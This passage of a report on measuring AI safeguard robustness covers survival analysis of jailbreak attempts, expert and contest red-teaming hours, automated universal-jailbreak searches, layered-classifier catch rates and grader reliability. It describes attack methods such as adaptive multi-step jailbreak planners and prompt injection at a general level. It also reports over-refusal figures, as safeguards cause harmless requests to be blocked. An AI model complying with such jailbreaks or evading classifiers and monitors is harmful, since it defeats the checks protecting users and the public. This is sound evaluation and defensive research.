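| 40 | Three run out of time (censored) | 3 | 0.45 |

If a tester falls ill after ten hours without getting through a layer, those ten hours still count, but the tester is left out of the calculation after that point. This is fair only if the reason for leaving has nothing to do with the tester's progress. Helping a team past a layer because it looks stuck, known as a leg-up, does not meet that condition.

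The area under the curve up to 40 hours is the *restricted mean*, the average effort when each tester's effort is counted only up to that limit. Here it is about 24 hours. The restricted mean is defined even if some testers would never succeed, but two restricted means are comparable only if they use the same limit.

If nobody succeeds, the curve stays flat at 1 and a simpler calculation is more useful. The highest success rate *p* reasonably compatible with *n* failures in a row is the one at which such a run would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, known as the "rule of three". After 300 failures in a row, the true rate could still be about 1%, so the testers can claim only that a success takes at least about 100 attempts on average. To claim a rate of at most one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

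The rule assumes that attempts are independent, but 300 rewordings of one idea are closer to a single attempt than to 300. The rule also applies only to the mix of requests and the kind of attacker in the test.

### Counting strategies against AI agents

In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) apply survival analysis to AI agents, which are language models that can operate software tools. They use 176 prompts from AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks, covering 44 tasks in four wordings each. Language models also run the attacks. One plans how to reach the prohibited goal in several steps, another carries out the plan, and two more judge whether the target agent refused and whether it completed each step. Human annotators checked samples of the judges' decisions and mostly agreed with them.

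Each prompt gets up to ten strategies of at most ten exchanges each, and the run ends with the first strategy that completes every step. That strategy's number is the survival time. If all ten strategies fail, the prompt is a censored observation. Because runs never stop early for any other reason, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is the share of prompts for which no strategy has yet succeeded.

Talokar and colleagues also propose a summary figure, "restricted mean jailbreak discovery". They take the share of prompts broken within one strategy, within two, and so on up to ten, and add the ten shares together. A prompt broken by the first strategy counts in all ten shares, while one not broken until the tenth counts in only one. If half the prompts against each of two models are eventually broken, the models have the same success rate. But the first model would score 5 if all those prompts were broken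 by the first strategy, and the second would score 0.5 if none were broken until the tenth.

In English, the attackers succeeded on 85% of the prompts against Qwen3-Next, 60% against Gemini 3 Flash and 44% against GPT-5.1. The rates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about 68% and 29% (averages of two published half-sets). All five models date from 2025. Their only protection in the main comparison was their own refusals, so these figures are for one layer. The published error margin for Qwen3-Next, about five percentage points either way, is what 176 unrelated prompts would give. Because four wordings of the same task are related, the real uncertainty is probably larger.

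The same data show that the constant-probability model can be badly wrong. Talokar and colleagues attacked three of the models in seven languages, and the success rate against GPT-5.1 was between 44% and 53% in each language. If all prompts were equally hard and the languages independent, about 99% of the prompts would have succeeded in at least one language, but only 77% did. For Gemini 3 Flash the corresponding figures are 99.9% and 82%. About a fifth of the prompts failed in every language, which looks much like the half-impossible mix in the earlier example. Part of the gap may instead arise because the attackers used the same English strategies in every language, and a poor strategy would tend to fail in all of them.

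The researchers compared languages using the *hazard*, the chance that the next strategy succeeds given that all earlier ones have failed. Because tasks differ in difficulty, they gave each task its own baseline hazard and estimated only the factor by which a language multiplies it, with English set at 1. For Urdu against Gemini 3 Flash, the 95% interval for this factor was 1.18 to 2.08, so attacks tended to succeed sooner than in English. For Telugu against Qwen3-Next, it was 0.44 to 0.74, so they tended to succeed later. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between languages. The researchers attributed the low Telugu figure mainly to the agent's faulty use of its tools in that language, so the extra effort attackers needed does not necessarily reflect better safeguards.

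Strategies also vary in length, from a few exchanges to ten, and in quality, depending on who devised them. When the researchers replaced the model that planned the attacks with a weaker one, the average score for harmful tasks completed fell from about 70% to 59%. Weakening only the models that carried out and judged the attacks changed the score by less than three points. Ten strategies from a skilled planner are therefore a tougher test than ten from a poor one, so results counted in strategies should name the planner.

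### Experiments with human attackers

The 1993 study by Olovsson and colleagues was a pilot, and as far as they knew the first experiment of its kind. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. They had ordinary accounts on a network of 22 workstations that other people used for their daily work, and nobody had planted any weaknesses. The researchers picked students with similar expertise, which kept skill roughly constant but did not measure it. They proposed to describe security by the probability that a system survives a given amount of effort without a breach, which is a survival curve with effort in place of time.

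Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers seldom succeed. A companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), which draws on an experiment with undergraduates, attributes any success in this phase to luck. In the standard attack phase, the chance of success is considerably higher. In the innovative phase it is low again, presumably because attackers have used up the known methods and must invent new ones.

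Within the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution. This is the continuous-time equivalent of a constant *p*, because the chance of a breach in the next hour doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional methods for modelling reliability might apply to security. Their data support this model only for the standard phase, and only for students repeatedly breaching 1990s computer systems. Attackers facing a single strong layer might never reach a standard phase.

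The constant rate also justifies a common summary, mean time to breach. Abraham and Nair (2015), in *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics Using Attack Graphs*, define it as the total time a red team spends trying to break in, divided by the number of breaches. The eight invented testers worked a total of 172 hours and got through four times, which gives 43 hours. The restricted mean was only 24 hours because it ignores everything after hour 40, whereas the 43-hour figure is based on the assumption that the three unsuccessful testers would have succeeded at the same rate as everyone else if they had continued. If attacks do go through three phases, the result also depends on when the exercise stops. A short exercise may end while the testers are still learning and make the system look stronger than it is.

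### Estimates without an attack

Timing real attackers is expensive, and some researchers have tried to calculate the time instead. McQueen and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, estimated how long it would take to break into one component of an industrial control system. Their model distinguishes three situations. The attacker may have a ready-made exploit for one of the component's known flaws, may have to find or write one, or may have to wait for a new flaw. With *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and *t*<sub>3</sub> as the average times in these situations, the expected time is

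*T* = *P*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *P*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *u*)*t*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *P*<sub>1</sub>)*u t*<sub>3</sub>,

where *P*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of having a ready-made exploit and *u* is the probability that the attacker can use none of the known flaws. The inputs differ greatly in quality.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws on the most exposed component | 19 before a security upgrade, 11 after | Counted with scanning tools and public lists |
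| Known flaws in all products | 9,447 | Counted in a public database |
| Ready-made exploits a novice has | 50 | Counted on one website |
| Ready-made exploits at three higher skill levels | 150, 250, 450 | Guessed |
| Time to break in with a ready-made exploit | 8 hours | Chosen "somewhat arbitrarily" after comparing two sources |
| Time for an exploit to appear | 5.8 days | Average from an industry report |
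| Time between new flaws | 30.42 days | Estimated from published data on operating systems |
| Share of flaws usable at each of four skill levels | 15%, 30%, 55%, 100% | One expert's rating of 20 flaws |

The upgrade removed 86% of the serious flaws that a scanner found in the whole system. On the most exposed component, the estimated time rose from 55.5 to 79.1 days for a novice and from 2.9 to 3.8 days for an expert. Counting repaired flaws can therefore greatly exaggerate the extra work an attacker faces.

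The estimates in days are much less trustworthy. For a component with no known flaws, the model gives 193 days for a novice and 21 for an expert. The only input that differs is the share of flaws each can use, so the ninefold gap comes from one person's opinion of 20 flaws. The novice's 15% is three flaws out of 20, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 3% to 38%. With those limits, the formula gives about 70 to more than 900 days. McQueen and colleagues say that they had not validated the estimates and that one of their assumptions, that exploits are spread evenly over all flaws, is incorrect. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* later addressed mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the model.

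Leversage and Byres proposed a different calculation in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (2008). They divide a map of the system into zones, predict an attacker's route with a model adapted from biologists' work on predators, and estimate the time spent at each stage. They give the result as an interval for an attacker of a stated skill level, which shows uncertainty that a single number of days would hide. But the stage times come from an estimation algorithm, so the width of the interval shows how much the estimates vary, not how far they are from real attackers' times.

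## How much effort have tests of AI safeguards taken?

Testers of AI safeguards have published figures for the effort that real attacks took, measured in hours for small expert teams, participants and hours for contests, and computing time or dollars for automated searches. Most of these figures are for finding a universal jailbreak, which is the effort *F* in the formula *F* + *nc*, and most cover a whole stack of defences.

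### Expert teams

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two AI systems that developers released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert tested each system for a universal jailbreak that would make it comply with a high proportion of requests about biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI notes that compliance does not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

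The two times measure different kinds of work. In the first test, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, so somebody else had already done most of the work counted in *F*. In the second, the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak. Ten minutes is a fair measure of the first system's protection at the time, since a criminal could have used the same public method. Without that method, the gap between the two systems would probably have been smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

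Chance may also explain some of the gap. Suppose each figure is a single timing, and times to success vary as widely as the exponential distribution that fitted the student experiments of the 1990s. Two equally strong systems would then differ 40-fold or more in about one comparison in 20. Experts' times probably vary less than that, and AISI has seen large differences in other comparisons, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though the 40-fold figure is rough.

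AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available methods while others took specialists many hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

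AISI attributes the gap between subjects partly to differences in the layers, because a company may build an extra monitor for one category of request but not others. Categories with few legitimate uses are also easier to block without annoying honest customers. Even within a category, AISI found that a system answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A company can therefore learn almost nothing about its protection against fraud, for example, from the number of hours measured for biology.

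More recent tests have concentrated on cyberattacks. In 2026 AISI's experts attacked the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so the six hours apply to an earlier version. A configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version worked, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

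OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in July, describes several rounds in which AISI attacked the safeguards and OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak that AISI reported. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. As in the GPT-5 tests, AISI's team had access that real attackers would lack. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, which suggests that each repair blocked one method without making the next much harder to find. The hours spent in each round would show whether that is right, but OpenAI doesn't report them.

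Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI mitigated everything they found before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that two months later, four private organisations tested the safeguards of its successor and found no qualifying jailbreak. A jailbreak qualified only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit and left the model able to do the relevant tasks well.

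This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, so there were jailbreaks for the private teams to find. OpenAI then added mitigations. Its account of Astra's jailbreak testing does not list a round with AISI, the team that had broken GPT-5.6 every time.

OpenAI has other evidence that the model itself has become harder to break. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous generation. This comparison may overstate the improvement. The fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card used prompts that attacking models had written to beat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI expected those earlier models to do badly. If the cyber tests contain similar prompts, part of the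 measured improvement comes from the choice of prompts.

### Contests and bounties

Contests draw on hundreds of people of mixed skill instead of a few experts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme for a prototype of Anthropic's input and output classifiers. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. To win, they needed a universal jailbreak that would extract detailed answers to ten prohibited questions, and nobody found one. However, the prototype refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical to deploy.

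In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack an improved version of its safeguards that refused far fewer harmless requests. The challenge had eight levels, each with its own prohibited question. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it in total. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

These totals are far larger than AISI's seven hours, but they average only about 16 hours per person in the first programme and 11 in the second. Hundreds of people who each work for a day or two repeat one another's early mistakes. Jonsson and Olovsson found that attackers seldom succeed while they are still learning, and many of the participants may never have got beyond that phase. One skilled attacker working for 3,000 hours would be a much harder test of the safeguards.

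The contest also produced too few successes to give a reliable average. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours suggests an average of 3,700 hours per jailbreak, but assuming a constant success rate, the 95% interval runs from about 700 hours to nearly 150,000.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for about 1,700 hours. The testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The successor may well be stronger, but this result isn't enough to show it. If testers found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in the public challenge, they would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time.

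OpenAI has also run bounties for biology. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer all ten biology and chemistry safety questions. The size of the prize shows how much OpenAI would pay for a jailbreak. To measure how much work one takes, the organisers would also have to log the hours of everyone who tried and gave up. Those hours are censored observations, meaning they give only a minimum for how long success would have taken.

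Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs larger public contests, many of them on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent act against its user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. That average combines strong and weak agents, easy and hard goals, and probably new and reused methods, so it is a poor measure of how long it takes to find a method.

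Testers can replay a contest's saved attacks against other models. AISI used attacks from this contest to check whether more capable models are harder to break. Capability, as measured by a test of scientific knowledge, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that a model's robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into its defences.

Gray Swan also took 1,810 selected prompt injections from its 2026 contests and replayed them against Astra with safeguards on. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all scenarios were equally hard, which is unlikely, these rates would mean an average of about 170 attempts per success for Astra and 48 for Sol. Live attackers might need fewer, because they could adapt to Astra's responses.

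### Automated attackers

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, searching for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6. A single A100 would have needed about 80 years to do the same work. OpenAI measured the best jailbreak it found by how many tasks the model could solve with it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. This is a demanding measure of success, because the jailbreak has to keep working through hundreds of steps in which the model uses software tools.

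| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking on, before further mitigations | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking on, after further mitigations | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the safeguards stopped about seven-eighths of the successes. The final zero shows only that the repair worked against this attack, which OpenAI had already seen when it strengthened the safeguards. To learn how much harder the repaired stack is to break, OpenAI would have to measure how long a new search takes to find another jailbreak.

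The 700,000 hours also cover the whole search, so they don't show how many hours one jailbreak took. A real attacker who ran a search on that scale would risk a ban.

OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU hours for Astra. That figure covers only one part of the testing, and it excludes the computing used by the attacking models in that part. OpenAI also says its attackers have become more efficient, so each hour now produces a better search. The figure therefore doesn't show that the company searched less hard.

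FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has tried to estimate the cost of a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies with the same attacks. They assembled 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All were fixed in advance, so the attacks did not change in response to the models' answers.

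The researchers tested combinations on 360 prohibited requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. A combination first had to succeed on half of eight requests in a field, then on half of 24 others. Combinations that passed both stages were tried on all 72 requests in the field, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

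| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. An answer counted as harmful only if all three automated graders marked it harmful, and in a check against 600 human judgements this method missed about 24% of the real successes. At that error rate, a combination would have to succeed on about 98% of requests for the graders to record a 75% success rate.

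The dollar figures are low partly because Timm and colleagues assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. A criminal would first have to build or steal something similar. Timm and colleagues consider the costs meaningful for comparing models, but not as absolute prices. The expert's results suggest that skill can greatly reduce the search. About one in 16 random combinations worked against Grok, compared with three out of four of the expert's.

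The zeros for Claude and GPT don't rule out universal jailbreaks. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean some 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a pool of more than 100 million combinations. Even so, the gap between companies is far too wide to be chance. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

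Newer versions do not improve in every field. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields they included about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more.

### When tests disagree

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in 1,500 attempts, but AISI found one in six hours. The same thing happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. The most likely explanation is that AISI's experts could adapt their attacks, with help from privileged access, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, but note that these can work especially well on the most robust models. Timing may also have mattered, because FAR.AI tested both models after release, when OpenAI had already changed the safeguards that AISI broke.

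So any claim of "no universal jailbreak found" needs to include a description of the attacker. A company could truthfully quote only FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.5 or only AISI's, but the two would give very different impressions.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *STACK* that human testing under a time limit can overstate security. An attacker with more time may defeat the layers in stages, which testers with a few days might never get to try. This objection is strongest against contests that end without a winner. It is weaker against AISI's results, because AISI got through the safeguards, and a successful test can't overstate security by stopping too early. But a better expert might still need less than seven hours.

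Outsiders can rarely check these figures, because testers keep successful methods secret to avoid helping criminals. FAR.AI offers its unredacted findings to governments, AI developers and established security researchers on request, which is a sensible compromise. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether two teams found the same weakness, and so whether a single patch would have stopped both attacks.

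Developers normally fix the weaknesses that testers report, often before the public can use the model. The published hours then apply to safeguards that have since changed. The next attacker may need more time, though hardly any more if the fix was narrow.

Having the same team repeat its test partly solves these problems. If AISI's experts are twice as fast as a typical criminal, their figures will be half what they should be each time, but they will still show a rise from ten minutes to seven hours. The tests must use the same kind of access and the same definition of success. Comparisons between teams work much less well, because differences in skill can't be separated from differences in defences.

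Even a single team's skill changes over time, though. OpenAI says that its private testers build up knowledge of its policies and safeguards from one launch to the next. Testers who get better will break unchanged defences faster, so if they take just as long as before, the defences have probably improved. If they take longer, the improvement is probably larger than the hours suggest. The comparison instead overstates the improvement when the earlier test relied on a public method that no longer works, as in AISI's 40-fold comparison.

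The team could deal with both problems by attacking an old, frozen version again alongside each new one. The change in the team's time on the old version would show how much the testers had improved. They would have to avoid the method they used the first time, but experts can't forget what they know, so some new testers would need to attack the old version too.

### Which layer took the time?

Of these sources, only OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra and its September post about Astra give separate figures for any layer. AISI's hours, the contest results and FAR.AI's costs cover whole systems. None of the effort figures comes with a time to detection.

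OpenAI's test of Astra's own refusals comes closest to measuring the effort needed to defeat a single layer. OpenAI turns off the production classifiers and lets automated attackers adapt over several exchanges. It then plots a survival curve, which shows how often the model withstands every attempt as the number of attempts grows. By this measure, Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI does not combine this curve with a matching one for the classifiers, so readers can't tell whether the refusals or the classifiers would delay an attacker longer.

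Even less is known about a whole-system figure such as AISI's seven hours, because it doesn't show how long each layer took to defeat. The expert may have spent ten minutes on the model's refusals and the rest on a monitor, or divided the time evenly between them. A developer deciding which layer to strengthen would choose differently in the two cases.

In the tests of Astra, the private organisations received feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack. If someone logged that feedback with the time of each attempt, OpenAI could probably work out how many attempts and hours the attackers spent on each stage.

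## How is a layer's catch rate measured, and what distorts it?

A company that logs every blocking decision can count the attempts each layer caught, but it still has to choose what to divide that count by. In the invented exercise of 1,000 attempts, the output classifier blocked 54, which is 90% of the attempts that reached it but 5.4% of all attempts.

### Three rates from one log

The three preventive layers caught 70%, 80% and 90% of the attempts that reached them, so the output classifier, which came last, looks like the best layer. The same catches are 70%, 24% and 5.4% of all 1,000 attempts, and by that measure it looks like the worst. Both rankings depend on the order of the layers, because the output classifier could block only what the other two had missed.

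A company considering removing a layer also needs to know the share of attempts that only that layer catches. Without the layer, these attempts would become full bypasses if attackers didn't change their behaviour. The log contains enough information to calculate this share exactly only for the output classifier. The 54 attempts it blocked had already passed both other layers, so its share is 5.4%. The other two layers have only a range, because later layers might have stopped all of the attempts they blocked or none. The share is between 0% and 70% for the input classifier and between 0% and 24% for the model's refusals.

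Silent scoring can replace these ranges with single figures because it records every layer's verdict on every attempt. Suppose it shows that the later layers would have stopped 680 of the 700 attempts that the input classifier caught, and that the output classifier would have stopped 150 of the 240 that the model refused.

| Layer | Share of arrivals caught (catch rate) | Share of all attempts caught | Share only this layer catches, from the log | The same share after silent scoring |
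|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 70% | 70% | 0% to 70% | 2% |
| Model's own refusal | 80% | 24% | 0% to 24% | 9% |
| Output classifier | 90% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Full bypasses would rise from 6 to 26 without the input classifier, to 60 without the output classifier, and to 96 without the model's refusals. Removing the input classifier would add the fewest bypasses, even though it catches more than twice as many attempts as the other two layers combined.

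### Small counts

The catch rates in the log rest on very different numbers of attempts. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals that also works for small counts, gives these 95% intervals:

| Layer | Caught / reached | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 700 / 1,000 | 70% | 67% to 73% |
| Model's own refusal | 240 / 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |
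| Output classifier | 54 / 60 | 90% | 80% to 95% |
| Monitor | 4 / 6 | 67% | 30% to 90% |

There is only weak evidence that the output classifier has a higher catch rate than the model's refusals. The monitor's figure is close to useless, since a monitor that misses most bypasses could catch four out of six, and so could one that catches nine in ten. The uncertainty is even greater if all six bypasses used the same universal jailbreak.

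### Thresholds and false positives

Most classifiers produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which they block. In bypass E, the output classifier gave the answer a score of 0.44, below its threshold of 0.50. A threshold of 0.40 would have stopped the bypass, but it would also have blocked every legitimate answer that scored between 0.40 and 0.50.

A catch rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate answers at a threshold of 0.50, but catches 97% and wrongly blocks 1% at 0.40. A service that gives a million legitimate answers a day would wrongly block 1,000 of them at the higher threshold and 10,000 at the lower one. An advertisement could truthfully quote both the 97% and the 0.1%, even though no threshold achieves both.

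### Seven safeguards and three kinds of attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on two small open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and ran each attack three times. Vicuna was the main target because its training does little to protect it. If a model refuses nearly everything, too few attacks succeed to compare the safeguards.

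The three classes of attack were unaltered requests, requests that all carried the same attack, and optimised attacks, in which software searched for a separate fluent wording for each request. The table shows the share of Vicuna's 100 requests that each safeguard blocked.

| Safeguard | How it works | Optimised | Fixed | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 0% | 100% | 0% |
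| Token-anomaly statistic | Looks for odd fragments of text, without using a model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | A separate model classifies requests and answers | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Middle probe | Reads the main model's internal activity halfway through the network | 0% | 22% | 89% |
| Early probe | Does the same nearer the start of the network | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Refusal prompt | A standing instruction encourages the model to refuse | No block decision | No block decision | No block decision |
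| Perturbation aggregator | Sends altered copies of the request and returns an answer of the majority type | No block decision | No block decision | No block decision |

The likelihood filter stopped every fixed attack and nothing else. If an exercise used the three classes in equal numbers, the filter's overall catch rate would be 33%, which doesn't match its rate on any of them. The middle probe would seem about as good at 37%, though it mostly catches unaltered requests, which the filter misses. An organiser could give the filter any catch rate from 0% to 100% by changing the mix of attacks. An exercise should therefore report catch rates separately for each class of attack.

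The guard model seems to be the exception, with a catch rate of at least 96% in every class, but it did worse in another test. Alotaibi and Ahmed added a second attacking program, a language model that reads the target's replies and revises its own attempts. The original search got harmful answers past the guard model in 3% of attempts, and the new program did so in 19%. The new program needed about a thirtieth as many tries per request, so extra tries can't explain its success. A company that had tested only against the original search would have greatly overestimated how well its best layer worked.

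A layer's catch rate can also depend on the model it protects. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 49% of optimised attacks, compared with none on the other model, and the early probe blocked 44% of unaltered requests, compared with 21%. The other three blocking layers had identical rates on both models. A company that replaces its main model should therefore retest any layer that reads the model's internal activity, even if the layer itself hasn't changed.

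The same experiment shows how much a false-positive rate depends on the legitimate requests in the test. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filter, the token-anomaly statistic and the probes so that each would block about 1% of a collection of 805 general instructions. At those thresholds, the middle probe also blocked 15% of 400 requests from a benchmark for excessive refusals, and 26% of 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The rate a company should expect therefore depends on its customers. A recipe site would probably see a rate near 1%, while a service for chemists or security researchers could see a far higher one.

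Layers that never block can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. With no safeguards, Vicuna refused 8% of the harmless counterparts. The refusal prompt raised this to 39%, with a 95% interval of 30% to 49%. The prompt cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 32% to 13%, but optimised attacks succeeded about as often as before (75% compared with 74%).

Some of the published intervals are probably too narrow for a reader who wants to generalise to other requests. The interval for the undefended model's 74% is 69% to 79%, about what 300 unrelated attempts would give. However, the 300 attempts were three attacks on each of 100 requests, and if one attack on a request succeeded, the others usually did too. The correlation between repeated runs was 0.62, so the 300 attempts give about as much information as 134 unrelated ones (300 / (1 + 2 × 0.62)). That widens the interval to about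 67% to 81%.

### Catches that prevent nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same 800 prompts through all seven safeguards. The original search had produced these prompts against the various safeguards and the undefended model. The results can be used to estimate how many prompts only one layer blocks. On Vicuna, the guard model blocked 786 of the 800, and the other four blocking layers together blocked at most 37. So at least 749 prompts, or 94% of the total, were blocked only by the guard model. The guard model missed 14 prompts, so at most 14 were blocked by just one of the other four layers.

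On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, a catch rate of 64%, but nearly all of the blocked prompts also failed when the researchers sent them to the undefended model. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts but protected the model better, because many of those would have succeeded.

Organisers can correct for this by calculating a second catch rate that counts only attempts known to succeed without the layer. This rate will be less precise because it uses fewer attempts, and it depends on somebody deciding which attempts succeeded.

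### Who decides that an attempt succeeded?

The log shows whether a classifier blocked a request, so that decision needs no judge. The model's own refusals do need one, because a model may refuse politely, give a vague answer that helps nobody, or apologise and then explain everything. The model's catch rate looks too high if the judge overlooks harmful answers, and too low if the judge counts useless answers as harmful.

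Researchers usually use another language model as the judge, because human judges are slow and expensive. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their automated grader the same text twice, in 6,474 pairs. It changed its verdict in 4.7% of pairs, even with settings that should have made its output as repeatable as possible. They therefore had it judge each answer five times and took the majority verdict.

The grader also refused to judge 240 of about 8,000 answers. A model trained to avoid harmful material tends to refuse the worst examples, so these refusals were not random. A grader from another developer judged 167 of the 240 to be successful attacks. Recording the refusals as failed attacks would have understated the success rate of optimised attacks by seven to nine percentage points for most safeguards.

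When both graders judged the same samples of 120 answers, they agreed on 78% to 87%. Two graders who both call most attacks successful will often agree by chance, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here kappa ranged from 0.33 to 0.59, which is conventionally described as fair to moderate agreement.

One of the two researchers then judged 618 answers without seeing the automated verdicts and counted 494 successes, compared with 402 in the automated grading. Most of these answers were in the sample because they were difficult to grade automatically, so the grader's error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower. But on 80 answers where all five automated verdicts agreed, the researcher disagreed with 17. A single annotator is also an imperfect standard, though this one gave the same verdict on 93% of the answers when judging them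 again later.

Replacing the automated verdicts with human ones raised the attack success rate by at most six points for any safeguard. A difference of that size can't explain the gap between 74% with no safeguards and 3% with the guard model, but it could change the ranking of the other six safeguards, most of which differ by only a few points.

### Comparing the judges

Several groups compared automated judges with human labels in 2026 and found differences far larger than six points. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 330 answers to jailbreak attempts, leaving out obvious refusals, and counted 73 (22%) as successful attacks. They then ran eight existing judges on the same answers. The published error rates imply that a judge called JailbreakRadar counted about 92% of the 330 as successes, while StrongREJECT counted about 8%.

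Part of this gap comes from different definitions of success. Huang and colleagues require a complete answer to the harmful question, whereas JailbreakRadar also accepts a partial one. Organisers should define success in writing before an exercise begins and pick a judge that applies that definition.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human label, can be high even when a judge is useless. One judge in this comparison reached 78% accuracy without finding any of the 73 successful attacks, because it labelled every attack a failure and 78% of them were. Recall and precision are more informative. *Recall* is the share of real successes that the judge finds, and *precision* is the share of attacks it labels successful that really are. Researchers often combine them into one score, F1, which is high only if both are high.

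Huang and colleagues report an F1 of 94% for their own judge, JailMeter, and 38% for StrongREJECT. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on the same 330 answers and found an F1 of 85% for StrongREJECT. Mu used StrongREJECT's published instructions but ran them on a different language model, one modified so that it would seldom refuse to judge harmful text. Researchers should therefore name both the judge and the model that ran it.

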